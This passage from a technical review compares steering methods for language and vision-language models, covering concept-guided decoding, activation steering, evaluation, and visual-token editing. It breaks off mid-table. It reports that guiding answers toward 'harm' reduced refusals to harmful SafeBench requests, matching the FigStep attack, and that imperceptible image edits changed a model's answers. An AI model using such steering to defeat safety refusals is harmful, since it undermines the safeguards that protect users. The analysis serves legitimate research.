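Most of Valois and colleagues' samples stayed fluent. But when they guided Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the contrast good.n.01 − evil.n.01, raising k for the same prompt made the text less fluent and less coherent. Some answers to harmful requests turned into incomprehensible loops.

They attribute the problem to top-k sampling, which also degrades at high k. But the problem affects the guided rule more, because top-k sampling still follows the probabilities within the shortlist, while the guided rule ignores them. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.97 after "The capital of France is", and the concept is irrelevant to the sentence. Top-k sampling with k = 5 will choose "Paris" at least 97 percent of the time. If the five concept scores differ only by chance, the guided rule will choose it about 20 percent of the time.

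Loops also arise because language models tend to assign a phrase a higher probability once it has appeared, which keeps it on the shortlist. If the phrase fitted the concept the first time, it will probably fit again, and a rule without randomness will keep choosing it.

Activation steering has similar problems. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports little effect at low strength and incoherent text at high strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven types of question. Larger coefficients made the questions fit the intended type better but eventually made them less fluent. For most types, a range of coefficients improved the fit while keeping fluency high. To find a setting in such a range, *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) chooses the layer and strength with the best concept score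 among those that keep at least 80 percent of the model's unsteered general score. One could choose k the same way.

A common remedy for loops is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that the text already contains. Krause and colleagues used one with GeDi. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) tested a penalty on activation steering, together with a step that restores each steered hidden state to its original length. Perplexity fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition fell to about a third. Only part of this result applies to concept-guided decoding, which doesn't change hidden states and so has no lengths to restore. A penalty on the logits would also have less effect under the top-k rule, because it can push a repeated token off the shortlist but doesn't affect the choice among the tokens that remain. Under the weighted rule, the penalty would affect every comparison.

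Valois and colleagues suggest trying a different concept when a loop appears, but don't report testing this. A more general remedy, also untested with concept frames, is to vary the length of the shortlist with top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the shortlist after "The capital of France is" would contain only "Paris", while all three words would remain after "I like".

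### Text that does not stop

A model ends its answer by generating a special end-of-text token. Valois and colleagues observe that this token rarely has the best concept score, so guided text tends to run on. In one sample, Gemma 2 9B without guidance completes "kids are" with "so cute" and stops. When guided by man.n.01 − woman.n.01, it generates "and adorable, they can do anything to get your heart mel" and breaks off mid-word.

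The top-k rule can pass over the end-of-text token even when its probability is close to 1. Under the weighted rule, if the end-of-text token has a probability of 0.97 and the best alternative 0.01, the alternative must score at least 4.57/λ higher to be chosen. At λ = 2 that is 2.29. If scores lie between −1 and 1, they can differ by at most 2, so the text ends. A top-p shortlist would also end the text here, as would a rule to stop whenever the end-of-text token is the most probable one. Valois and colleagues tested none of these. Pascual and colleagues switched guidance off once the keywords had appeared, which worked in their experiments, but they also fixed a maximum length.

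### Guidance where the concept is irrelevant

The top-k rule applies the concept to every token, including commas, numbers and the second halves of words. Valois and colleagues found that most of their inputs had little to do with the concepts they tested, and they call constant steering impractical. The rule picks the candidate with the highest score, however small the scores are, so a difference of 0.001 between two candidates can replace the most probable token just as a difference of 0.6 can.

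The decoder could replace the most probable token only when another candidate's concept score is higher by some minimum amount. With a threshold of 0.3 in the earlier example, "football" would not replace "beef" at k = 2, since it scores only 0.25 higher, but "fruits" would at k = 3. The threshold would have to exceed the differences that arise by chance. One could estimate these by scoring the same candidates against frames built from shuffled word lists. Valois and colleagues acknowledge that guidance needs tuning so that it applies selectively, but they did not test such a threshold.

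Another option is to guide only part of the text, which researchers have tried with activation steering. Prefix Steering, from *One Token Can Be Enough*, changes the hidden state only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next few. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) steered a speech model when a user interrupted it. Steering for three time steps worked best, and results gradually worsened with longer spans. That task required a quick change of behaviour, so the result is weak evidence for how long to steer an essay toward a topic.

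With the top-k rule, setting k back to 1 after the first few tokens would limit guidance to the start of the answer. The tokens already chosen stay in the text and influence what follows. Guiding only the first 10 tokens of a 200-token answer with k = 3 would take 220 passes instead of 600, and the model could end the answer normally. Whether the concept would still be noticeable by the end probably depends on the prompt. An opening such as "I like fruits" puts few constraints on the rest of the text.

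## Measuring whether steering worked and what it damaged

Suppose a model writes a restaurant review under guidance toward "vegetarian". To judge the result, we need to measure whether the review expresses the concept, for instance by recommending the lentils over the steak. We also need to measure whether it is still a fluent review of that restaurant, and whether unrelated content, such as the prices and opening hours, stays the same.

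Damage to unrelated content is the hardest to check, because changing a single word can alter everything the model writes after it. A steered review and an unsteered one can contain the same facts in almost entirely different sentences, so counting matching words would exaggerate the damage. Researchers usually compare the texts on properties that steering wasn't meant to change instead, such as politeness or accuracy on a maths test.

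A method can do well on one measurement by failing another. The word "tofu" repeated forty times expresses the concept, and an unsteered review is perfectly fluent. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, therefore combined ratings of concept expression (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f) into a harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

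Each AxBench rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the score is 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept is rated 0, 2 and 2, so it scores 0 even though its ordinary average is 1.33. AxBench doesn't rate whether unrelated content stays the same.

### Circular measurement

A higher concept score is not enough to show that guidance worked. At each step, the top-k rule keeps the candidate with the highest concept score, so the score tends to rise whatever the concept frame represents. Even a frame built from random dictionary words would raise the score, and the increase would grow with k.

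Activation steering has the same problem. Adding αv to a hidden state h changes its projection on v to

(h + αv)·v = h·v + α‖v‖².

If v has length one, adding αv to the activations at a layer raises their projection onto v by exactly α, even if v is random and the text turns into gibberish.

Valois and colleagues scored their gender and race runs only by projection. They cite an argument that a strong theoretical basis matters more than metrics that another black-box model could naively maximise. But this objection to metrics applies most strongly to projection, because their decoder maximises it directly.

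Building the guiding frame from half of the word list and the scoring frame from the other half would make the measurement less circular. Guiding with a random frame should then leave the score about the same. Both frames would still come from the same model's vectors, so the test could not show whether a reader would notice the concept.

### Human raters, classifiers, word counts and model judges

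Human ratings come closest to what most people mean by a text expressing a concept, but they are slow and expensive to collect. Raters also disagree, so a study needs several per text, and they must not know which texts were steered.

A separately trained classifier is fast and consistent, but it learns whatever separated the classes in its training texts. If its training texts about women often mentioned nurses, it may count "nurse" as female. A decoder that only produced stereotypes would then get a high score for expressing gender. Classifiers can also assign high confidence to repetitive or broken text unlike anything in their training data.

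Word counts are easy to check, but they miss paraphrases and count every repetition when the text is stuck in a loop. Counting the words used to build the concept frame is also partly circular, so the count should use other words for the same concept.

Most recent studies use a model judge because it can rate almost any concept from a written description. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, inspected texts rated by AxBench's judge and found several that received a concept score of 0 even though they matched the target concept or came close. In a small trial, Danish bachelor students rated some aspects more generously than the judge, GPT-4o mini. The trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favoured particular steering methods, but it was too small to rule this out.

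A second judge from a different model family can reveal some rating errors. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model rated some of the texts that a Gemma model had rated, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. High agreement suggests that the ratings are reproducible, but both judges could still make the same mistake.

### The original paper's results across models

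Valois and colleagues compared models by relative projection, the projection of the guided text minus that of the unguided text. In every model, most inputs had a relative projection near zero, meaning that guidance barely changed the text even by the method's own score. They expected this because most of their prompts had nothing to do with gender or race. The top-k rule raises the score only relative to the other candidates, and the candidates' scores may hardly differ when none of them has much to do with the concept.

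The spread was slightly larger for woman − man than for black − white in all the models. This may be because ordinary text often involves a choice between "he" and "she" but seldom between words for race. Models of different sizes responded similarly, except for Phi 3 small, which varied most.

Valois and colleagues take the similar results for the smaller models as a sign that their representations converge. The relative projection is poorly suited to that conclusion because it depends on the length of the hidden states. If one model's hidden states are three times as long as another's, the same change in angle gives three times the relative projection. Phi 3 small may respond more erratically to guidance, or it may just have longer hidden states. Dividing each model's relative projections by the standard deviation of its unguided projections would make the models easier to compare.

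Valois and colleagues report no independent ratings of concept expression or fluency for the gender and race runs. They give sample texts, but these cannot show how often guidance succeeds.

They used an independent measure only for harmful requests. They gave nine text models the 500 requests in SafeBench, which cover topics such as fraud and malware, and guided the answers toward "harm" and away from "safe". An answer counted as compliant if it contained neither a refusal phrase, such as "sorry", nor a repetition loop. The average compliance rate was 66.1 percent without guidance, 71.2 percent with guidance by single token vectors, and 76.8 percent with guidance by frames. Compliance was higher with frames than with token vectors in eight of the nine models. But compared with no guidance, frames lowered compliance from 55.4 to 51.0 percent in Gemma 2 2B and from 85.6 to 82.4 percent in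 Llama 3.1 8B. In five vision-language models, frames raised average compliance from 38.1 to 89.3 percent, about the same as FigStep, an existing attack that uses images.

This measure shows that the models refused less often, not that their answers expressed harm. Valois and colleagues acknowledge that matching phrases is brittle and a poor measure of how helpful the answers were. They did not test a random frame. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, so any rule that often passes over the most probable token might prevent them, whatever its concept. Choosing at random among the same k candidates would have shown how much of the drop in refusals came from the concept.

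### Inputs that move the wrong way

The most careful evidence on reliability comes from activation steering. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied widely from input to input. How well steering worked depended more on the dataset, and therefore on the behaviour being steered, than on the model. For several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt made steering fail.

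Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set covering one behaviour, such as honesty. They built difference-in-means vectors for the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 250 questions per set. They then measured, on 500 other questions, how much steering changed the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour relative to that of the other answer.

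The average effect was positive, but steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should move about half of the questions each way, so by this measure steering in the worst dataset was no more consistent than chance. The average can be positive even when many questions move the wrong way. For example, if two thirds rise by 3 points and one third fall by 3, the mean is still a gain of 1.

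Steering worked better when the differences between matching and non-matching answers in the training data pointed in similar directions, and when the hidden states for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering vector. Both can be checked before steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. For a concept built from words, the closest equivalent is the cosine between a held-out word and the average of the others, but nobody has tested whether it predicts how well a concept frame guides text.

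Braun and colleagues also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions, worked examples or a prefilled answer. No kind was clearly best, yet vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Nearly perpendicular vectors can thus have similar average effects. If so, good steering results do not show that a particular vector is the direction the model uses for the behaviour.

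### Comparison with plain prompting

The simplest way to get a concept into a text is to prompt for it. Wu and colleagues compared prompting with other methods on 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, steering at two layers of each model. For every concept, they generated answers to 10 ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, which they placed before the instruction.

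They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text. The detection score in the table, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
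| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Difference in means had the highest average detection score but steered far worse than prompting. A direction that is excellent for detecting a concept can therefore be poor for steering. Prompting's lead was also larger in the bigger model, where prompting scored about 1.07, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 in the smaller one.

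Jørgensen and Hansen showed that sparse autoencoders had scored poorly partly because their features were badly labelled. They matched features to topics using tagged posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the sites' topics, steering then came close to LoRA's score in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the new labels and remained ahead. Comparing steering with prompting is right for someone who only wants to control the output, although Jørgensen and Hansen point out that it may seem unfair because these models were trained to follow instructions. Someone studying a model's vectors, however, learns little even from a prompt that works well.

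A newer benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. To assess damage, it measured knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, as well as fluency and relevance. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more damage overall. For methods with adjustable strength, damage generally grew as the concept became stronger.

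The table gives some of their results for Gemma 2 2B on 50 concepts. Each cell lists the result for English prompts, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. All changes are relative to the unsteered model in the same language, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
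| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), is an activation steering method designed to mimic prompting by varying the steering strength from token to token. It expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but in English it lost over four times as much relevance. Difference in means kept its small gain in concept expression in other languages, but its losses more than doubled. Measuring only the concept would have suggested that the difference-in-means vector worked equally well in every language.

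### Side effects on other behaviour

Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative, in Gemma 3 4B and 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. Steering could reliably change roughly 50 of these behaviours in each model. For each one, the researchers generated answers to 96 prompts at five steering strengths, with four answers per prompt at each strength. A judge rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a line for each prompt to estimate how fast each rating changed as the steering grew stronger.

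Depending on the model, 33 to 50 percent of behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths. Random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects came from the particular directions, not from disturbing the model in general.

Angles between directions predicted these side effects poorly. The best of several similarity measures, some of which used whitening, explained at most 23 percent of the variance. One reason is that two concepts can affect each other differently. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two concept directions is the same whichever one is steered, so it cannot predict both effects. Steering one concept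 may therefore change another even if their directions are at right angles.

Much of the variation followed a single pattern, with answers becoming either more elaborate or more terse. Length alone explained at most 19 percent of the side effects. Length is still worth checking separately in concept-guided decoding, because answers tend to continue past their natural end.

### Differences between models

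*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether published steering methods work on models other than those in the original studies, using up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One method, function vectors, replaces the worked examples in a prompt with a vector added to the hidden states. The paper tested it on 11 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. With the default settings, only 20 percent of model-task pairs reached at least 90 percent of the accuracy they had with five worked examples. Searching for the best settings raised that share to 52 percent.

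DoLa is closer to concept-guided decoding than methods that edit hidden states, because it changes only token probabilities. It favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one, which is meant to make answers more factual. On TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, DoLa improved two of ten models, left five unchanged and made three worse. Accuracy rose from 26 to 32 percent in the first-generation Llama 7B, which belongs to the model family used in the original DoLa study, but fell from 44 to 39 percent in Qwen 2 72B.

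About half of the gain that DoLa's original study reported for Llama 7B on one measure came from a scoring error. The study added up raw scores without first converting them to probabilities, which could favour an answer because of its length. It reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 in the measure, which tracks how much probability goes to true answers. With the conversion, Da Silva and colleagues found a rise to only 0.52.

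### What should carry over to choosing tokens

None of these studies tested concept-guided decoding. Apart from DoLa and the prompting and fine-tuning baselines, all the methods they tested change hidden states. Their exact numbers, such as the third of inputs that moved the wrong way, should not be applied to the top-k rule.

The effect of guided decoding probably also varies between inputs and between models, because guidance can only choose from the model's shortlist of candidate tokens, which depends on the prompt, the model and how it splits words into tokens. Cases where guidance moves the text away from the concept would be harder to notice. The most probable token is always on the shortlist, so at each step the chosen token's concept score is at least as high as that token's. Only an independent measure could show that the text had moved away from the concept.

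Steering by choosing tokens can pick a bad token, which then affects the rest of the answer. It never pushes a hidden state to a value that no text would produce, so the damage is likely to differ from that caused by editing hidden states. On a multiple-choice test, if k is 4 and the four most probable tokens are the letters A to D, the rule picks the letter that best fits the concept, even if the model gives another letter a much higher probability. Accuracy would fall to about 25 percent if the concept had nothing to do with the questions.

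Nobody has compared concept-guided decoding with prompting on the same task. Prompting needs one pass per token instead of k, and no access to hidden states. It clearly beat simple steering vectors, so it is reasonable to expect that it would also control text better than the top-k rule.

### A minimal test

A basic test of concept-guided decoding needs the following runs, all scored by at least one measure that does not use the model's own vectors.

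1. **No steering.** Generate an answer to every prompt with k = 1 and compare each guided answer with the unguided answer to the same prompt. Report the share of prompts that moved the wrong way as well as the average change.
2. **A random direction.** Guide with several frames built from shuffled word lists of the same size and token counts. Any loss of fluency these cause comes from passing over the most probable token, and only the difference between these runs and the real concept is evidence for the concept.
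3. **The opposite concept.** If "woman rather than man" increases mentions of family, "man rather than woman" should reduce them. If both increase them, the change is not specific to the contrast. Yang and colleagues used a reversal like this when weak steering unexpectedly improved some unrelated abilities. The improvements disappeared or turned into losses, so they did depend on the direction.
4. **Several strengths.** Try k = 2, 3 and 5, and report concept expression, fluency and unrelated content at each. A single setting can make a method look better or worse than it is.
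5. **Held-out prompts.** Choose k on one set of prompts and report results on another. If 14 settings were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still appear about 1.7 standard deviations better than average.

Adding a run with a plain instruction, such as "write this from a vegetarian's point of view", allows a comparison with prompting and takes almost no extra work. With 100 prompts, three values of k and three random frames, the whole test requires 1,700 texts. Ong and colleagues could detect changes of about 0.1 points on a four-point scale using 96 prompts with 20 answers to each. A test with one answer per setting would miss effects that small.

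## Steering what a vision-language model sees

Valois and colleagues used vision-language models only to test whether guided decoding weakens refusals, and found that it does. They ran their gender and race tests on text models. Guided decoding can add the word "pink" to the caption of a yellow taxi, but it leaves the visual tokens unchanged, so they still represent the taxi as yellow.

Changing those tokens requires a direction in their space, and a word's own vector works poorly. When De Senneville and colleagues edited objects' visual tokens with the input embeddings of colour words, which lie in the same space, Qwen3-VL-4B named the intended colour in only 6.8 percent of cases. Directions derived from a question to the model worked far better.

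### From a question to a direction

Decoder-as-a-Probe, or DaP, starts with a fixed question, such as "Which word best describes the color of this object?" With the question fixed, the language model is a function from visual tokens to the hidden state that determines the answer. This function is not linear, but small changes to the tokens have roughly linear effects, which a Jacobian describes. The method has four steps:

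1. Average the visual tokens that cover the object, which gives one vector v̂.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the answer's hidden state with respect to v̂.
3. Repeat this for a few images and average the results into one matrix J.
4. For any answer word y, compute Jᵀu(y). Moving the object's visual tokens in this direction raises the logit of y fastest.

The J-lens uses the same algebra, but its Jacobian is an average over ordinary text. In DaP, the question selects the attribute, so the same taxi has one set of directions for its colour and another for its material. For open questions like these, the images need no labels, because the model's own answers define the function. The method also works with yes-no questions, where a concept that takes several tokens, such as "riding a horse", can go into the question and the answer is still a single token.

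To make the yellow taxi pink, one computes

δ = Jᵀ(u(pink) − u(yellow))

and replaces every visual token v that covers the taxi with

v + α‖v̂‖ δ/‖δ‖.

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as v̂. If the linear approximation were exact, the edit would raise the logit of "pink" relative to "yellow" by α‖v̂‖‖δ‖. For example, if v̂ has length 10, δ has length 0.8, and the logit of "yellow" starts 6 higher, an edit with α = 1 would shift the difference by 8. The logit of "pink" would then be 2 higher, making "pink" about seven times as probable as "yellow".

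To use one matrix for the whole object, DaP makes the simplifying assumptions that tokens outside the object do not affect the answer and that all tokens on the object matter equally.

### How often the edits work

De Senneville and colleagues tested DaP on photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset with labels for objects' colours, materials, shapes and activities. In each category, they built J from images of the four most common values, such as the four most common colours. They then edited other objects and asked about them in different words. They counted an edit as a success only if the target word was the model's most probable next token out of the whole vocabulary.

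The table gives success rates, in percent, for steering Qwen3-VL-4B at α = 1. The images used to build the directions included the target values for the first four rows but not those for the last.

| Method | Images per concept | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaP | 16 | 83.5 | 82.2 | 86.3 | 80.3 | 43.8 |
| DaP | 1 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 57.2 | 27.5 |
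| Trained linear classifier | 256 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 42.8 | 44.2 | 5.0 |
| Class averages | 256 | 39.8 | 42.3 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| DaP, new values | 16 | 25.2 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 35.1 | 20.7 |

With 16 images per colour, DaP succeeded in 83.5 percent of cases, compared with 57.0 percent for a classifier trained on 256. Its success rate fell to 25.2 percent for new colours, though a classifier trained on four colours has no direction for a fifth. In four other models, DaP's success rate ranged from 69.8 to 77.0 percent for familiar colours and from 9.0 to 22.8 percent for new ones.

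Changing what an object is, for example from a dog to a wolf, was harder than changing its colour. De Senneville and colleagues attribute this to an object's identity taking up a large part of its visual tokens. Bhattacharjee similarly had difficulty making LLaVA-1.5 mention absent objects.

An edit as long as the average token could easily change other things. To compare side effects, the researchers adjusted the strength of each method until it succeeded 40 percent of the time, then asked about unrelated properties. For yes-no attributes, with 16 positive and 16 negative examples each, DaP changed the object's name in 4.7 percent of cases and the trained classifier in 16.8 percent. For colours, materials, shapes and activities, where the classifier had 256 images per concept, the rates were closer, at 8.7 percent for DaP and 10.9 percent for the classifier.

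DaP looks for the most efficient way to change an answer, so an edit could change the word "yellow" to "pink" without making the visual tokens resemble those of a pink taxi. Some results count against this. Directions built with an English question worked equally well when the researchers asked about the colour in Chinese, with 83.0 percent success. The edits also affected answers to indirect questions. When asked what was unusual about the picture, the model mentioned a pink taxi. After an edit that removed "blurry", it described a moving car as stopped. In a sequence of synthetic images that changed gradually from yellow to red, the visual tokens moved in a straight line when plotted against the DaP directions for the two colours.

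Another experiment shows that the directions need not match what people see. De Senneville and colleagues made changes invisible to the human eye in a photograph of a dress, so that its visual tokens moved toward "damaged". Ministral 3 3B then answered that the dress was not in good condition, and the altered photograph also affected larger models in the same family.

### Attributes that one direction misses

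Visual Attributes in the Wild includes the label "caucasian". In the detection test, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers matched the dataset 93.2 percent of the time when it was asked directly whether a person fitted the label. The DaP direction for the same question matched the dataset 59.5 percent of the time, and the trained classifier and the class averages each matched it 51.4 percent of the time. For steering, the paper pools "caucasian" with 569 other yes-no attributes and reports that edits succeeded 89.5 percent of the time on average.

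The detection percentages are consistent with a test set of 74 photographs, of which DaP would have classified 44 correctly. If half of the photographs show the attribute, random guessing would do at least this well about 7 percent of the time. The DaP direction may therefore contain almost no usable information about the attribute, even though the model can clearly get that information from the image.

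De Senneville and colleagues suspect the averaging causes the gap. The model may detect the attribute from a face that covers only a few of the person's visual tokens. If the face takes up 5 of 100 tokens, averaging shrinks a signal found only in the face to a twentieth of its size. "Laughing" and "black haired" show similar gaps, which fits this explanation. But "pale blue" and "bright blue" also show similar gaps, and they need not concern a small part of an object. For those, the tokens may contain the information in a form that no single direction captures. Averaging only the face tokens would help distinguish the two explanations.

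This gap limits what a race direction can show about the model. If editing the visual tokens along the "caucasian" direction doesn't change the model's decisions, they could still depend on race, because the model detects race in ways that the direction misses. For the same reason, the model could probably still answer the question if the direction were removed from the tokens.

Some of DaP's other failures resemble those of word lists. DaP reads only the first token of the answer to an open question, so it represents "maroon" by "mar". Steering toward maroon never succeeded, and in 11 of 19 attempts the model answered "brown". "Orange" is both a colour and a fruit, and when naming objects, DaP called 20 percent of the orange-coloured ones "orange" although they weren't oranges, compared with 4 percent for the model itself. Questions can also be ambiguous. When asked "What state is this in?",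 the model gave answers such as "California", and the directions built from that question pointed toward US states.

### Directions from simple images and from text

Averaging can work much better than it did in those tests if the images are simple enough. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, made synthetic pictures of a single coloured shape in different positions. For each of six colours, they averaged the relevant visual tokens and removed the part that lay along the overall average. To change red to blue in a photograph, they replaced every visual token h with

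h − (h·r)r + (h·r)b,

where r and b are the unit vectors for red and blue. The edit takes whatever amount of red a token contains and adds the same amount of blue, so it needs no setting for strength and hardly changes tokens with little red in them. After this edit, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue, in otherwise normal prose.

On 60 photographs, with 300 edits per model, these vectors changed the reported colour to the target in 84.7 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 88.4 percent for InternVL2.5 and 95.7 percent for Gemma 3. Vectors from trained classifiers succeeded in only 3.7 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, and in 61.1 percent for InternVL2.5.

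In de Senneville and colleagues' tests, trained classifiers had worked better than averages for colour. The two teams used different classifiers and edits, but the difference in images probably explains much of the reversal. Red and blue examples in the synthetic pictures differ only in colour, while the average for "yellow" in ordinary photographs also includes features of taxis and bananas.

Savietto and colleagues also tested combinations such as "red square" in synthetic scenes with several objects. An edit counted as successful only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. Edits using averages succeeded in 78.1 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, 75.3 percent for Gemma 3 and 35.9 percent for InternVL2.5.

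The same vectors also predict the models' mistakes. The models had to determine whether a certain object, such as a purple heart, was in a picture with up to 40 shapes. Accuracy was lower when the object's vector was more similar to that of another shape in the picture, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.97. These correlations use average accuracy across groups of trials, so they overstate how well similarity predicts any single answer. They still connect the vectors to what the models do without steering, which successful edits alone cannot do.

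A direction for visual content can come from a text model. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes experiments on models built by adding vision to an existing text model. The researchers took a vector for "red" from the text model Gemma 2 9B and added it to the hidden states of the image tokens at layer 20 of PaliGemma 2 10B. Given a plain yellow-orange image, the model still called it yellow-orange at a strength of about 25, but orange at 50 and red at 75. This is only one image, but the intermediate answer suggests that the text vector combined with the colour already there.

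The researchers also tried to make models answer visual questions more accurately. To build a "counting" vector, they took 20 sentences such as "There are three apples", averaged the hidden states of words like "three", and subtracted the average hidden state of the other words. With this vector, Idefics3-8B's accuracy on counting objects in simple computer-generated scenes rose from 59.8 to 94.0 percent. Text-derived vectors raised accuracy on a test of spatial relations by up to 15.8 points. Across all the new datasets, vectors built this way raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 point for the best of 30 prompts.

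This differs from Wu and colleagues' result for text, where prompting did far better, but the tasks also differ. It is easy to prompt a model to write about a topic, whereas prompting it to pay attention to the number of objects may not help it count them. The vectors were easy to make, but choosing the best layer and strength took 500 to 600 labelled examples per task. Adding a vector unrelated to counting, at the same layer and strength, would show how much of the gain depends on the concept.

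Steering can also help name a direction whose meaning is unknown. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives the model an empty image and steers it with one image feature, so that the model's description suggests a name for that feature. The empty image contains nothing else to describe, but the description should still be compared with one from the same image without steering.

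### Gender and race in captions and answers

In *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues used activation steering to make captions gender-neutral by changing only the words. One version always added the same vector, the average difference between hidden states for neutral and gendered captions. The other grouped the hidden states into clusters and moved each gendered cluster toward the nearest neutral one.

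In LLaVA-1.5, the single vector neutralised 232 of 794 gendered terms, and the cluster-based version neutralised 632. Typically, "a man riding a dirt bike" became "a person riding a dirt bike". The cluster-based version was less effective in other models, neutralising 315 of 815 terms in Idefics2 and 300 of 926 in Qwen2-VL. The new captions don't mention gender, but the rest of a caption could still depend on whether the photograph shows a man or a woman.

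This steering can also make correct answers wrong. When Khayatan and colleagues steered LLaVA from "yes" to "no", 828 answers changed, and accuracy on yes-no questions fell from 90.8 to 69.0 percent. Accuracy on other questions fell by about two points.

In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's answers depend less on gender or race. Their method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (CED), combines the model's predictions for a photograph with its predictions for an altered representation of the same photograph. For example, if the photograph shows a man, CED shifts the representation toward "woman".

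To find the directions, they took 1,000 images of people from each group, with gender and race labels from public datasets. At every layer from the visual encoder to the projector, they trained a linear classifier to separate two groups and used its weights as the direction d. For race, they did this for every pair among White, Black, Asian and Indian. The edit at each layer is

h′ = h − α·g·σ·d,

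where g is the classifier's estimate of the person's group, σ is the standard deviation of the values at that layer and α is the strength. The factor g makes the edit lead away from the person's own group. The method alters only these representations and never creates a new photograph.

The language model then processes both versions. For each new token, CED applies the unembedding vectors to several middle and late layers and picks the layer where the two versions' predictions differ most. It takes a weighted sum of the two sets of logits from that layer and skips the remaining layers. The version with lower uncertainty about a token gets more weight, but at the default setting the weights always lie between 0.41 and 0.59, so the result is close to a plain average. Finally, CED excludes tokens whose probability for the original photograph was less than a tenth of the top token's.

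To see why this reduces bias, let z(man) and z(woman) be the logits for two photographs that differ only in the person's gender. If the edit swapped gender perfectly, CED would combine z(man) and z(woman) for both photographs, and the answers could differ only because of that last exclusion rule. Any other remaining bias comes from imperfect swaps. The directions may also include features that correlate with gender in the training photographs, such as hair length. This is acceptable for reducing bias, but it means the swap doesn't isolate gender.

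Xiao and colleagues tested three models. In GenderBias-VL, the model chooses between two occupations, such as lawyer and legal secretary, for synthetic images of the same scene with a man or a woman. In ModSCAN, the model chooses which of several faces fits an occupation, a description or a character trait. VisBias compares descriptions of men and women in the same occupations by counting stereotyped words and measuring how positive the text is. MMBench and MMMU test general ability. Each cell in the table gives the score without CED and then with it. The last column averages the changes over the models and, for ModSCAN, also over its three question types.

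| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL2 | Average change from the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias, GenderBias-VL | 23.24 → 7.90 | 15.70 → 4.10 | 16.21 → 9.12 | −61.21% |
| Race bias, ModSCAN | 5.96 → 2.71 | 5.41 → 2.52 | 4.50 → 2.89 | −47.97% |
| Stereotyped words, VisBias | 9.34 → 5.27 | 11.68 → 6.50 | 9.28 → 6.80 | −38.22% |
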